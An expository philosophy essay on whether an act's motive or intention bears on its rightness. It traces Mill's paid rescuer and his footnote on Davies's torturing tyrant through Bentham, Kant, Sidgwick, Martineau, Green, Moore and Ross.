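Critics also complained that utilitarianism makes people cold, because they look at the consequences of actions and ignore the character behind them. Mill replied that if this means utilitarians don't let their opinion of a person affect their judgment of the act, it is an objection to having any moral standard at all. No known standard, he wrote, makes an action good or bad because a good or a bad man did it.

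This is true of most standards, but character and motive are different. A generally mean person can do one generous act from a generous motive, and a theory could count the motive while ignoring the meanness. Hume came close to such a theory, since he applied his point about virtuous motives to duty as well as to merit.

Mill acknowledged that a right action does not always show a virtuous character, and that blameworthy actions "often proceed from qualities entitled to praise". When this is evident, he wrote, it changes utilitarians' judgment of the agent but not of the act. He also admitted that some utilitarians had cultivated their moral feelings but neglected their sympathies and artistic perceptions, which was his complaint about Bentham in 1838. But he thought that what people do over the years is the best evidence of their character, and he refused to call any disposition good if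 it mostly leads to bad conduct.

### Three Kantian complaints

Mill says only that the paid rescuer does what is morally right, and Kant says much the same of the shopkeeper's honest prices. Neither thinks that hoping for a reward is to a person's credit, so a Kantian who objected that Mill gives the rescuer unearned credit would be misreading him.

In 1861 Mill judges the rescue to be right and allows that the rescuer's character may be mediocre. Kant also wants to judge how much credit the man deserves for this rescue, which Mill does not address. The man's character does not settle it, since someone with a poor character can occasionally act well for a good reason. Mill could have built an answer from his essay on Bentham, where he says an action can be admirable because of the qualities it shows. Nothing in *Utilitarianism* rules this out, but he does not repeat it there.

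The second complaint is that Mill values sacrifice only for its results. He can accept much of this without embarrassment, since he still praises the person when he calls readiness for sacrifice the highest virtue. He is warmer than Kant about people who die saving others, and doesn't share Kant's worry that the man at the shipwreck violated a duty to himself. If that man's death saved several others, it is a clear example of the sacrifice Mill honours.

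The disagreement is clearer in the case Kant admired most, the witness who accepts torture rather than commit perjury. Mill can defend him, because he thought that even a small departure from truthfulness weakens the trust on which human well-being depends. But this defence relies on the lie's effect on trust, and Mill allowed lies that would save someone from great and undeserved harm. If a false oath would do no damage and would save an innocent family, Kant's witness must still refuse, whereas Mill would have to consider whether refusing would be a waste. The case also makes Mill's question to the martyr look less decisive than he supposed. Some people would probably refuse to lie under oath even if they thought nobody would benefit, and it is not obvious that all of them are like the ascetic on his pillar.

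Finally, the Kantian may object that Mill gives the good will no worth of its own. But the two agree more about the failed rescuer than this suggests. Mill judges a disposition by its predominant tendency, and one strong current does not change the kind of conduct that her courage and sense of duty usually produce, so he can think as highly of her as of the dutiful rescuer. He also accepts that people value virtue for its own sake, and says that virtue has then become part of their happiness.

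Kant compares a good will to a jewel that would keep its full worth even in a person who never managed to do anyone any good, and he thinks its worth explains why other things are worth having. For Mill, a good will is good because of what wills of that kind generally do for people, or because having one is part of a happy life. If conscientiousness reliably made everyone miserable, Mill would have to stop calling it a virtue. They also disagree about a villain who prospers. Kant's impartial spectator takes no satisfaction in the villain's happiness, while Mill's "disinterested and benevolent spectator" counts it like anyone else's, although he may find it useful to punish the man. Kant's position rests largely on his judgement about the jewel, and Mill's on the claim that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. Someone who doubts Mill's claim can accept everything he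 says about the rule of action and the motive and still agree with Kant about the good will.

### Wrongness and punishment

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill gives an account of wrongness that fits awkwardly with the second chapter. People do not call an act wrong, he says, unless they mean that the person ought to be punished for it "in some way or other", whether by law, by public opinion or by his own conscience. A duty is something that others may exact from a person, as they exact a debt. People admire someone for doing certain other things, and may even despise him for not doing them, without thinking he is bound to do them.

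The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "sanction utilitarianism". With V again standing for the good an act would produce minus the bad, the two accounts are:

- Chapter 2, as most interpreters read it: x is wrong if and only if V(y) > V(x) for some act y that the agent could do instead.
- Chapter 5: x is wrong if and only if V(punishing x) ≥ V(z) for every other response z that people could make to x.

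Punishment here includes blame and remorse. Mill does not say whether punishing must be the best response or only a useful one, and the second formula assumes it must be the best.

The two formulas can disagree. The rescuer who dived in without noticing the rope did less good than she could have done, so she acted wrongly by the first formula. Scolding her would probably only discourage the next rescuer, so she did not act wrongly by the second. The second verdict is closer to common sense, and it leaves room for acts that go beyond duty. But the Stanford entry points out a problem with the second formula. Punishing is itself an act, so if the formula covers every act, whether it is wrong to punish someone depends on whether it would be useful to punish the punisher, and so on without end. If punishing is instead right simply when it does the most good, the first formula applies to punishments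 and the second to everything else, and Mill gives no reason for treating them differently.

Motive may have something to do with the morality of an action after all, because it can affect whether punishment, including blame, is useful. Suppose that two teachers tell a struggling pianist, in the same words, that she will never play professionally. One wants to spare her years of disappointment, and the other enjoys her distress. The news hurts her equally and does her equal good whichever teacher delivers it. Blaming the cruel teacher might curb his cruelty, while blaming the kind one would only make him less honest. The cruel teacher may therefore have acted wrongly by the formula from chapter 5, and the kind one not, although their acts had the same effects on her.

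Mill could reply that punishment should depend on general rules about kinds of act, because the public cannot reliably see motives. Smith had warned what courts would become if they tried to judge motives. This reply works for law and public opinion but less well for conscience, Mill's third punishment, because a person has some access to his own motives. But in most cases, the motive will probably affect how much someone should suffer for an act, not whether the act was wrong. A betrayer who meant well can feel a little remorse, while one who did it for money should feel a great deal. Mill's paid rescuer should not be blamed on either account, because blaming people who save lives for money would mean fewer people are rescued.

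Jacobson thinks that chapter 5 gives Mill's real view. He argues that Mill identified wrong acts with blameworthy ones, and that the famous principle in chapter 2 was only a creed that all utilitarians could share. He cites an 1862 letter to the historian George Grote, in which Mill explained that people must not be required to give up even a lesser good of their own for another person's greater good, unless a general rule has given that person a right to it. The letter is strong evidence of Mill's view of sacrifice. It also answers a part of the complaint about high standards that the distinction between rule and motive does not answer, because a rule that lets people act from any motive could still require them to give up anything that would do someone else slightly more good.

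The letter is weaker evidence that Mill had abandoned the standard of chapter 2, which requires a person to be "strictly impartial" between his own happiness and that of others. Jacobson reads this requirement as distinguishing utilitarianism from egoism by making everyone's happiness equally valuable, without giving everyone the same duties. The Stanford entry identifies several passages in the same chapter that commit Mill to judging acts directly by their utility, and concludes that he never reconciled the two accounts. That seems the safer conclusion. His flat statement that motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action is secure only if acts are judged directly by their utility.

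### The Spectator's reviews

The London weekly *The Spectator* criticised the essay in October 1861, when Mill had published only part of it, and again in April 1863, after it came out as a book. Neither review discusses the paid rescuer or the betrayer. The reviewers were more interested in where utilitarians get their sense of obligation.

The *Spectator*'s *Utilitarianism and the "Saturday Review"* was partly an argument against the rival *Saturday Review*, which had defended Mill by separating the question of what is right from the question of why anyone should do it. The *Saturday Review* had said that utilitarianism answers only the first. The *Spectator* reviewer replied that Mill would be astonished to hear this, because he made happiness both the measure of right action and the source of its authority. On the *Saturday Review*'s theory, happiness would be like the mercury in a barometer,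 which indicates a change in the weather without being the change.

The reviewer then described a weak swimmer who jumps overboard in a gale to keep a man who cannot swim afloat until the crew lowers a boat. The swimmer will very likely die, and he has only a small chance of saving the other man. People call this noble. If the two lives hold equal happiness, jumping increases expected happiness only if it adds more to the other man's chance of living than it takes from the swimmer's own, and in the reviewer's example it adds much less. The reviewer argued that Mill must therefore call the act wrong, unless he says that the joy of saving a life is a higher kind of pleasure. But the swimmer may act from a "dead sense of duty" and expect no joy.

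Mill's distinction allows a reply that The Spectator does not consider, which is that the jump may be a mistake even though the man who makes it has the highest virtue. People who call the act noble would then be praising what it shows about him, which is how Mill understood admiration in 1838. *A System of Logic* would let him go further and justify the jump itself, if a world with such people in it is happier on the whole. But this second reply is hard to reconcile with his remark that a fruitless sacrifice is wasted, and he would have to choose between calling the jump justified and calling it a noble error.

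By 1863 the reviewer had the whole book and was still unconvinced. The Spectator's *Mr. J. S. Mill on Utilitarianism* takes the case of a hungry man who is thinking of stealing a loaf. Mill requires him to count the owner's happiness equally with his own. The reviewer argues that if the man asks why he should, when he does not care about it equally, Mill can only say "you ought", and concludes that Mill has relied on conscience without admitting it. Mill discusses conscience at length in his third chapter, where he describes it as a feeling in the mind, a pain that comes with violating duty. He says that believers in any moral standard have to rely on it. This explains what holds back a would-be thief who has the feeling. Mill conceded that someone without it will respond only to external pressures, such as other people's disapproval, but he thought the same was true of every other moral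 system.

The review ends with a rival theory, that motives should be ranked by "their intrinsic worth", which might be the degree to which each can reflect the perfection of God. The reviewer thought it a mistake to rank motives by the pleasures they lead to, because they exist and move people before they bring anyone any pleasure. This theory is closer to Kant than to Mill, since it gives motives a value that does not depend on their results, although its test is religious. The Spectator does not explain how such a ranking would show which acts are right. Even if duty ranks far above the hope of reward, a man on the bank who feels only the hope of reward still ought to dive in. The reviewer admitted that it is easier to criticise a false theory than to supply a true one, and said that nobody could expect the second from "a mere reviewer".

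## The tyrant who rescues his enemy: Davies's objection and Mill's footnote

The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies told Mill that a rescue can have a motive so bad that nobody would call it right. Mill answered in a long footnote to *Utilitarianism* that Davies had confused motive with intention. He added that utilitarians, Bentham most of all, had taken more pains to illustrate this distinction than any other point.

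### Bentham on intention

Bentham wrote *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) largely to base criminal law on utilitarian principles, so he needed to know how an offender's state of mind bears on how harmful his act is. He began by distinguishing acts from their consequences. For example, someone who intends only to touch a man may still hurt him.

Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the agent to act, and obliquely intentional if the agent saw that it was likely but was not moved by the prospect. He divided directly intentional consequences into ultimately intentional ones, which the agent wants even if nothing further comes of them, and mediately intentional ones, which the agent wants only because they lead to something else.

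His example is King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. If he shot the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of killing him, the death was ultimately intentional, and if he did it to rob the body, the death was mediately intentional. If it never occurred to him that the king was in danger, the death was unintentional.

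The paid rescuer and the torturing rescuer both intend the drowning man's survival as a means, one to collecting a reward and the other to torturing him. Their intentions have the same structure, but the two men differ in what they mean to do next.

### Bentham on motives and dispositions

Bentham wrote that a motive is "nothing more than pleasure or pain, operating in a certain manner". He argued that no kind of motive is bad in itself, because pleasure is the only thing good in itself and every motive is the prospect of gaining some pleasure or avoiding some pain. This argument works only if it makes no difference what a person takes pleasure in. Bentham accepted that, and said that every sort of pleasure is good.

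Bentham gave examples of the same motive leading to both good and bad acts. A man who wants money might murder his customer's enemy or plough his customer's field. A curious boy might read an improving book or let a mad ox loose in a crowd. Bentham thought ordinary language hides the fact that the motive is the same in each case. People call the desire for money "avarice" when they dislike what it has led to and "industry" when they approve, so the statement that avarice is a bad motive is true only because of what the word means. He made the same case in *A Table of the Springs of Action*, where he complained that moralists and politicians constantly contrasted good motives with bad ones.

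He did allow that a motive can be good or bad on a particular occasion, mainly because of the intention it produces. The intention is good or bad according to the consequences it aims at.

What people can properly call good or bad in a man, according to Bentham, is his disposition. By this he meant whatever is lasting in someone's frame of mind, though he considered it a convenient fiction. People are fairly consistent, so an observer can make a reasonable guess at someone's disposition from a single act. The guess should depend on the motive and on whether the act looked harmful or helpful to the agent beforehand. How things turned out is no guide. Most of Bentham's examples involve bakers:

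| Motive | Helpful act | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | A baker sells bread to a hungry man: no sign either way | A man steals bread: bad disposition |
| Good will | A baker gives a poor man a loaf: good disposition | A father steals a loaf for his starving children: doubtful, but probably not bad |
| Ill will | A man prosecutes a cheating baker because of a quarrel: no sign either way | A man steals a baker's bread just to hurt him, and destroys it: bad disposition |

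The paid rescuer is like the baker who sells his bread, and nobody can tell from the rescue whether he is better or worse than his neighbours. The failed rescuer expected to save a life, so the two deaths do not count against her. The torturing rescuer, like the man who destroyed the bread, acts from ill will and knows he will do harm.

### Davies's two cases and Mill's reply

In Davies's first case, a man jumps into the sea to escape a tyrant, who saves him from drowning only in order to inflict "more exquisite tortures" on him. Davies asked whether it would "tend to clearness" to call this rescue morally right. In his second case, a man betrays a trust he received from a friend, because carrying it out would fatally injure the friend or someone close to him. Davies asked whether a utilitarian would have to call this a crime, as much as if the man had done it from the meanest motive.

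Mill's reply in *Utilitarianism* has four steps:

1. The tyrant does not differ only in motive from someone who saves a drowning man out of duty or benevolence, because "the act itself is different".
2. It is different because pulling the man out is just the start of a longer act, which is "far more atrocious" than letting him drown.
3. The morality of an action "depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the agent wills to do.
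4. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. When it makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality. It can still make a great difference to what we think of the agent, especially if it is a sign of a good or bad disposition.

The fourth step is close to Bentham's view. The third goes further than Bentham, who treated intention as one of several things that bear on an act's harmfulness, along with the circumstances and the agent's knowledge of them.

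The fourth step also qualifies the main text, where Mill had written that motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action. The tyrant's hatred matters to the morality of what he does because it gives him the plan to torture. By contrast, Bentham's quarrelsome prosecutor and a public-spirited neighbour would both set out to get the cheating baker convicted, so by Mill's test they would be doing the same thing and both be right to do it, although only the neighbour's motive is to his credit.

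Mill added the note after *Utilitarianism* first came out as a book. The first edition (1863) has the sentence about the drowning man without the note, while the seventh (1879) includes the note, with the critic's name spelled "Davis". This counts against the occasional suggestion that Mill later dropped the note. He died six years before the seventh edition, so someone else could have restored a note he had cut, but it is simpler to suppose that he never cut it. He also left the original sentence unchanged, which Sverdlik takes as a sign that he still found it persuasive.

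### Whether the torture is part of the rescue

The first two steps depend on counting the rescue and the torture as one act. That is natural enough if the tyrant pulls the man on board and starts torturing him at once. But suppose the tyrant first nurses him for a month, because a healthy prisoner will last longer. The tyrant then seems to have done several things, beginning with saving a life and ending with torture, and someone could reasonably call the first right and the last wrong.

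Bentham's chapter on intention gives some support both to counting the tyrant's rescue and later torture of his enemy as one act and to counting them as two. Bentham says that acts have stages, and that a man who runs at someone to knock him down is already in the first stage of a single act. The rescue could be a first stage too. But Bentham also distinguishes intending the consequences of an act from having a "distant intention" to produce similar consequences by some later act. His example is a man who means to knock someone down but has done nothing about it when a third person does it instead. The tyrant falls somewhere between these two cases, because he has begun to carry out his plan but still has to decide to go on with it once his enemy is on deck. Mill offers no rule for deciding where one act stops and the next begins.

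He did not need one, because a utilitarian can condemn the rescue even if it is a separate act. Its consequences include what the tyrant will do to the man, and if the man dies in agony when he would otherwise have drowned, the rescue has made things worse. Mill's wording makes this easier to argue. Davies's tyrant wants to torture his enemy, while Mill's wants "to kill him by torture". A man who survived the torture and lived for another forty years might well be better off than if he had drowned. The torture would be just as cruel, but Mill could no longer be sure that rescuing and torturing the man was worse than leaving him in the sea.

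The usual comparative criterion raises another difficulty because it covers everything the tyrant could do, including pulling the man out and letting him go. That would be better than either torturing him or letting him drown, so the tyrant acts wrongly whether he carries out his plan or stays on deck. Whether he should dive in depends on how he should regard his own future cruelty. If he has to treat it as a fixed fact, he should probably leave the man to drown. If it is still up to him, he should rescue the man and then treat him decently. Mill compares the torture only with leaving the man to drown, so his note does not settle whether the tyrant should dive in.

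### If the tyrant relents

Suppose the tyrant dives in intending to torture his enemy, but takes pity on him as he lies coughing on the deck and sends him home. An onlooker would have seen the same events if the tyrant had acted from duty.

Mill's second step does not apply here, because the atrocious act that the rescue was meant to begin never took place. His third step still applies, since the tyrant willed something atrocious when he dived. In Davies's original case the two steps lead to the same conclusion, so Mill had no reason to ask which one he was relying on.

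A utilitarian who judges by what actually happened will say that the rescue turned out to be right, or at least much better than leaving the man to drown. One who judges by what was likely needs to know how firm the tyrant's resolve was. Let the value of the man's drowning be zero. Let G be how much better it would be if he went free, H how much worse if he died under torture, and p the probability, at the moment of the dive, that the tyrant will go through with it. The expected value of the rescue is then

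(1 − p)G − pH,

which is greater than zero when p < G/(G + H). If G and H are equal, diving in is better than leaving the man in the water as long as the tyrant is more likely than not to lose his nerve. On this view his intention matters only as evidence of what he will do, and a cruel man who is known to be weak-willed may do better to dive in than to stay where he is.

Bentham's account of disposition gives a more satisfying answer, but to a question about the tyrant's character rather than his act. Bentham held that if someone expects to do harm, we have just as much reason to think badly of him when the act turns out to be harmless. But the tyrant also spared the man out of pity, so the evidence about his disposition conflicts. The most natural verdict on his conduct is that he was wrong to set out and right to stop. Mill could agree, since what the tyrant wills to do can change by the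 time the man is on deck.

### Why a utilitarian should care about intention

The third step makes rightness depend entirely on intention and not at all on motive. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, finds this odd because both can influence the consequences of what people do, so one might expect a utilitarian to treat them alike. Dancy (2000), in *Mill's Puzzling Footnote*, discusses several possible interpretations, and Schmidt-Petri (2013), *Mill and the Footnote on Davies*, is also about this footnote.

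Mill says that no utilitarian would have disagreed if Davies had written that the "rightness or wrongness" of saving a man depends on the intention. This makes it hard to read "the morality of the action" as something other than its rightness, a reading that would let Mill leave rightness to the consequences.

Ridge tries to make sense of the remark by drawing on Mill's theory of action and other parts of his moral philosophy. The theory of action does seem to help. In *A System of Logic*, Mill defined an action as a volition, or intention to produce an effect, together with the effect that follows. The intention is therefore part of the act, while the motive is a feeling that comes before it. A utilitarian has to identify an act before he can ask whether it has the best consequences, and knowing the intention helps him do so. This fits Mill's opening claim that the tyrant's act is different,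 but it fits the word "entirely" less well. The dutiful and failed rescuers have the same intention, but by Mill's definition their acts differ because the effects do, and if consequences decide what is right, only one of the two did right.

Mill may instead have meant that we should judge an act by the consequences its agent intended. Bentham had already said that an intention is good or bad according to the consequences it aims at, so on this reading Mill is still judging by consequences. Both the dutiful and the failed rescuer then did right. This reading is close to Mill's 1838 view that rightness depends on foreseeable consequences, and it is probably the best way to understand the note. It is harder to reconcile with his letter to Venn, in which he said that an act's moral status depends on the utility of its own consequences.

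This reading works only if "intention" covers what Bentham called oblique intention. When Tyrrel shoots at the stag, knowing that he may well hit the king, he does not will the king's death in any ordinary sense, but a utilitarian can hardly ignore that death. Mill's phrase "what the agent wills to do" is too narrow to cover this case, and Sidgwick later adopted a broader definition.

Even the broader definition does not cover carelessness. Smith's man who throws a stone over a wall into the street may not be thinking about passers-by. If he kills one, the death is unintentional by Bentham's definition, and if morality depends entirely on intention, he has done nothing wrong. Bentham could avoid this conclusion because he discussed what the agent knew about the circumstances under a separate heading. Mill's word in 1838, "foreseeable", would also have covered the stone-thrower. Mill was probably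 thinking only of the tyrant, who was not careless, when he wrote "entirely".

The fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* suggests another explanation. If an act is wrong when punishing it is useful, intention matters because punishment and blame discourage people from setting out to do harm, whether or not harm results. But blame can also discourage bad motives, as it might with the teacher who enjoys telling a pianist that she will never succeed. So this explains why a utilitarian should care about intention, but not why he should ignore motive.

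Sverdlik finds the note less persuasive than the passage it defends. A good reason to agree is that the note weakens Mill's own example of the paid rescuer. In Bentham's terms, the paid rescuer ultimately intends to get the money. He therefore wills something that the dutiful rescuer does not, and by the reasoning Mill applied to the tyrant, his act is different too. Mill can reply that the act is equally right, because asking for a reward does little harm. That is plausible, but the two rescuers then no longer differ only in motive. The example shows that a further aim need not make a rescue wrong if the aim is harmless, which Davies had not denied.

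### The betrayed friend

Mill quoted Davies's second case in full but answered only the first. The second is more awkward for him. In Mill's own example, a man betrays one friend to serve another, whereas the man in Davies's case betrays a friend to protect that same friend or someone close to him. Davies called it a stock illustration, and may have been thinking of something like the case in Plato's *Republic* of a man whose friend leaves weapons with him, goes mad, and asks for them back.

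The principles in the note do suggest an answer. The man who keeps the weapons intends to prevent a death, while someone who keeps them to sell intends something else. If morality depends on intention, these are different acts, and Mill has no reason to call the first a crime. He could add that Davies had again mistaken an intention for a motive.

But this answer complicates the example in the main text, where Mill wrote that the man who betrays a friend is guilty of a crime "even if his object be to serve another friend". A person's object is what he is trying to achieve, so it belongs with his intention, and by the third step it ought to count. Mill can still condemn the man by counting everything he wills, including the harm to the first friend and the damage to trust as well as the benefit to the second. Mill would then need to show that the harm outweighs the benefit, which his example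 does not do.

Davies also asked whether the well-meaning betrayer is guilty "as much as" one who acts from the meanest motive. Bentham had considered a similar question. François Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France in 1610, was to die by torture, and Bentham imagined that Ravaillac's son smuggled poison to him to give him an easier death. Bentham was willing to grant that this would be wrong and that the law should punish it. But he doubted that it showed a bad disposition, since there was little reason to think that the son would break the law for a selfish purpose. Mill could have said, similarly, that a betrayer who means well but does more harm than good has committed the crime, but that people can still think far better of him than of someone who did it for money.

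## Rightness separated from moral goodness, from Sidgwick to Ross

Mill held that a motive does not affect an act's rightness unless it changes what the agent sets out to do. In the 1880s, James Martineau and T. H. Green tied the moral standing of an act much more closely to its motive. Sidgwick answered Martineau in detail, and G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross later added their own arguments for separating rightness from motive. Ross sided with Mill on this point even though he rejected utilitarianism.

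### Martineau's ranking of motives

Martineau, a Unitarian minister, argued that people morally approve or condemn only persons. Nobody holds a storm guilty for sinking a ship. He inferred that people who judge an act are really judging the motive behind it, which he called its spring of action. If a man decides to strike his neighbour but sudden paralysis stops his arm, Martineau holds that the decision is already a new act and counts against him.

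He also thought that nobody can judge a motive in isolation. The agent must feel at least two motives at once and be able to follow either. A Spectator review of May 1885 quoted the resulting rule that an action is right if "in presence of a lower principle" it "follows a higher", and wrong if it does the reverse.

To make the rule usable, Martineau sorted motives into thirteen classes. Sidgwick reproduces the scale in *Methods of Ethics*, which he first published in 1874 and kept revising. Counting from the lowest, vindictiveness is in the first class, love of ease in the second, love of gain in the fifth, fear and resentment in the seventh, and compassion in the twelfth, below only reverence.

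Martineau's best example against Bentham is a son who gives up a fortune to pay his father's debts. Suppose the son also looks forward to the applause. Martineau argued that Bentham would have to count the applause as one more pleasure and so think better of the act. Martineau thought worse of it, because he ranked love of praise below the sense of justice, and he was confident that most people would agree. They probably would agree that the son deserves less credit. But the creditors get the same money either way, and Mill could say that paying them is equally right.

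Martineau's rule gives odd results when applied to saving a drowning man. A rescuer who dives in from compassion despite her fear acts rightly. So does a paid rescuer who overcomes only laziness, because love of gain ranks above love of ease. But if the paid rescuer is afraid, he acts wrongly by saving the man, because he follows love of gain, the fifth class of motive, over fear, which ranks higher as the seventh. Martineau could reply that anyone watching a man drown must also feel some compassion, and that compassion and love of gain together overcome the fear. His rule would then have to rank mixtures of motives.

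Sidgwick thought it was hopeless to judge acts by ranking their motives. He imagined an injured man whose pity inclines him to spare his attacker, while a regard for justice and a desire for revenge both incline him to punish. If pity ranks between the other two, the man can apply the ranking only by measuring how much of each he feels, and Sidgwick did not believe people can do this.

He also denied that we should always act on the higher motive. Someone whose love of gain makes him work too long ought to give in to his love of ease. Resentment ranks well below compassion, but it helps to get criminals punished, and Sidgwick agreed with Bishop Butler that it is a useful "balance to the weakness of pity". Martineau had condemned a ship's captain who, in fog near a dangerous shore, is too lazy to slow down and take soundings. Sidgwick condemned him too, but because a wreck matters far more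 than the captain's comfort. His reason was not that fear is a nobler motive than love of ease, since nobody would think better of the captain for being afraid if he had nothing to fear.

Sidgwick allowed that the scale might be a rough guide to which desires people should encourage. But he expected to decide any serious conflict by comparing the effects of the courses of action. He added that deliberate malevolence is the only motive people commonly judge bad in itself, and that they make exceptions even then, for example for righteous indignation.

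### Green on motives and consequences

Green, an Oxford philosopher, believed that a moral act expresses the agent's character and that we can understand it only from the inside. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published after his death, he held that an act's consequences, rightly estimated, would match the goodness of its motive. He judged consequences by whether the act helped to make people better, not by how much pleasure it produced. The Spectator's *Professor Green's Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) notes that he rejected both hedonism and Mill's utilitarianism. In his view, if a good motive seems to have had bad results, we have not looked at enough of them or have measured them in the wrong way.

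This is very hard to test. The dutiful and paid rescuers each save a life, so Green would have to find the difference in how the two rescues affect the character of everyone involved. To match the failed rescuer's motive with good results, he would have to suppose that her example improved enough people to outweigh two deaths. It may have, but nobody could find out. Someone who insists that it must have, because her motive was good, is no longer relying on evidence about consequences.

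Even a perfect match would not show that motives make acts right. Mill could accept the match and say that consequences make acts right, and that motives are a reliable sign of those consequences.

### Sidgwick on intention, affection and duty

Sidgwick used "intention" broadly enough to include foreseen side effects. His reason, given in the extracts collected in Lee's *Sigwick on Motive and Intention* (2010), is that nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen harm by saying that she did not want it, since she chose it along with the act's other effects.

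Sidgwick's example is a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life. The man's motive is good, but his intention may be wrong because he foresees the harm the false oath will do. Sidgwick concluded that judgements of right and wrong, strictly speaking, "relate to intentions, as distinguished from motives".

Sidgwick made one concession to people who think a bad motive spoils an act. We ought to suppress bad motives as far as we can, so an intention that does not include this effort is not wholly right. But a person cannot pursue something she wants without acting from her desire for it. Bentham's quarrelsome neighbour can try to forget his quarrel with the cheating baker, but if he still wants to see the baker suffer, prosecuting the baker will satisfy that desire. If the baker deserves prosecution and nobody else will bring the case, this seems a poor reason to let him go.

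Sidgwick also had a better way than Mill's of handling the case of a tyrant who rescues his enemy and nurses him for a month before torturing him. When an act belongs to a series, Sidgwick thought we could legitimately judge either the intention of the particular act or that of the whole series. We can therefore approve of saving the enemy's life and condemn the plan it serves, without first deciding whether the tyrant has performed one act or several. But we cannot give a single answer to whether the tyrant acted rightly.

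Like Mill, Sidgwick thought that universal happiness could be the standard of right action without being everyone's motive. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* quotes him as saying that if people produce more happiness by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

He used this against Kant's view of duty. People would rather receive a kindness from someone who is fond of them, he wrote, and a kindness without affection has "something harsh and dry" about it. A patient may be glad that a friend came to the hospital, then less glad to learn that the friend considered the visit an obligation. Duty is not the best motive for acts like this, though the drowning man is unlikely to care about his rescuer's motive, at least until he is safe.

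The example makes it harder to separate motive strictly from rightness. If affection makes the visit more welcome, the motive has changed the visit's consequences, which a utilitarian has to count. Sverdlik thinks Sidgwick took this point to apply only to virtue or praise.

### Moore's distinctions

Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, was a consequentialist who valued personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty far more than pleasure alone. In *Ethics* (1912) he granted that people take motives into account in moral judgements, and are often justified in doing so. But he thought that people who believe motive affects rightness are confusing rightness with something else.

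They may be judging whether the motive is good in itself. If it is, the dutiful rescue contains something valuable that the paid rescue lacks, although Moore thought this made it no more right. Sverdlik argues that Moore's own values should have led him to the opposite conclusion. Or they may be judging whether the motive usually leads to right acts, as malice usually does not. Or they may be asking whether the agent deserves praise or blame. Moore took this last question to be about a further act, praising or blaming the agent, which may be right or wrong whatever the agent did. A man who did harm from a motive that seldom leads to harm needs less blame to deter him from doing it again.

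This account of desert is less convincing than the distinction it supports. If praising the failed rescuer would tempt weaker swimmers into the same current, it might be wrong to praise her, but most people would say she still deserved it.

Moore also used the distinction to defend judging rightness by actual consequences. He considered someone who takes every care to choose the best course but does harm because of an unforeseeable accident. Moore said that she acted wrongly, which most people hesitate to say, but that she is not to blame and may even deserve praise. He also accepted that a man who chooses what he has every reason to think is the worse course, which by luck turns out to be the better one, has done right but may deserve the strongest condemnation.

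If the failed rescuer had every reason to expect success, Moore would therefore say that she acted wrongly, but perhaps still praise her for acting as she did. He admitted that this seems strange when she is still on the bank asking what she ought to do, since everyone would tell her to dive in. He replied that they would be justified in saying so because it was probably true, even though it turned out to be false.

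### Ross's two arguments

Ross, an Oxford philosopher and deontologist, thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for injuries and doing good. Each is a prima facie duty, which means it binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. A promise can therefore bind someone even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

Ross began *The Right and the Good* (1930) with a man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of being taken to court. Some people say the man did what was right, and others deny it because they see no moral value in what he did. Ross thought that the man had done right but that his doing it had no moral value. He proposed using "act" for the thing done and "action" for the doing of it from a particular motive, so that a right act can be a morally bad action, and a wrong act a morally good one. For Ross, any value in paying a debt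 comes from the motive. Orsi's *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* quotes his claim that the payment is in itself "no addition to the sum of values in the universe".

*The Right and the Morally Good* (Crisp, 2007) reprints Ross's opening chapter with a commentary. The chapter contains two arguments that nobody can have a duty to act from a particular motive.

One argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". People cannot produce a motive in themselves at a moment's notice. A rescuer who feels no compassion for a drowning man can try to become more compassionate over the years, but she cannot do it while he is drowning. Since her duty is to act now, it cannot include acting from compassion.

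Crisp objects that she may already feel compassion, and then nothing seems to prevent her from having a duty to act on it. Ross answered this later in *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939), a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics*. Suppose someone wants to help one person and hurt another. Ross agreed that she ought to do what her kindness suggests, but he held that it is her duty because she thinks it will help, not because she will be acting from kindness. This is plausible, but it depends on his view of what makes acts right and adds little to the argument about choice.

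Ross's other argument concerns the motive of duty. Suppose a woman's whole duty is to return a borrowed book from a sense of duty.

1. Her sense of duty must be the thought "it is my duty to return the book".
2. That thought does not mention a motive. If her duty is to return the book from a sense of duty, she has described it wrongly.
3. We could correct her thought to "it is my duty to return the book from the sense that it is my duty to return the book".
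4. But the end of this sentence again describes her duty without a motive. However often we correct it, the same problem returns.

Ross concluded that the borrower's duty is simply to return the book. Hume had pointed to a similar circularity to argue that some motive other than duty must first make an act virtuous. Ross instead took it to show that an act can be a duty whatever its motive.

Crisp thinks the contradiction is only apparent. The full description of the woman's duty could be "return the book from a sense of duty", while the thought that moves her is only "I ought to return the book". That thought is true, though incomplete. In the same way, someone might have a duty to help others out of concern for them, without having to think about a duty to be concerned.

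This seems a good reply to anyone who claims to find a strict contradiction. But the woman must still see something about returning the book, apart from her motive, that makes it her duty. Ross said in 1939 that the regress proves only that acting from duty cannot be our sole duty. When L. A. Reid suggested that it might be an additional one, Ross returned to the point about choice. If the woman is not already acting from duty, she cannot switch to that motive on the spot, and if she is, she has nothing left to choose.

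He also offered a simpler argument. A conscientious person deciding what to do intends to act from duty whichever option she chooses. Since her motive would be the same in every case, it cannot be what makes one option her duty. This argument works well for the dutiful rescuer on the bank, but it does not show that malice can never make an act wrong, because the torturing rescuer is not deliberating in that way.

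Some critics objected that on Ross's view a man could do his whole duty by paying his debts and telling the truth purely from self-interest. Ross replied that such a man would have neglected one of his most important duties, which is to cultivate a sense of duty.

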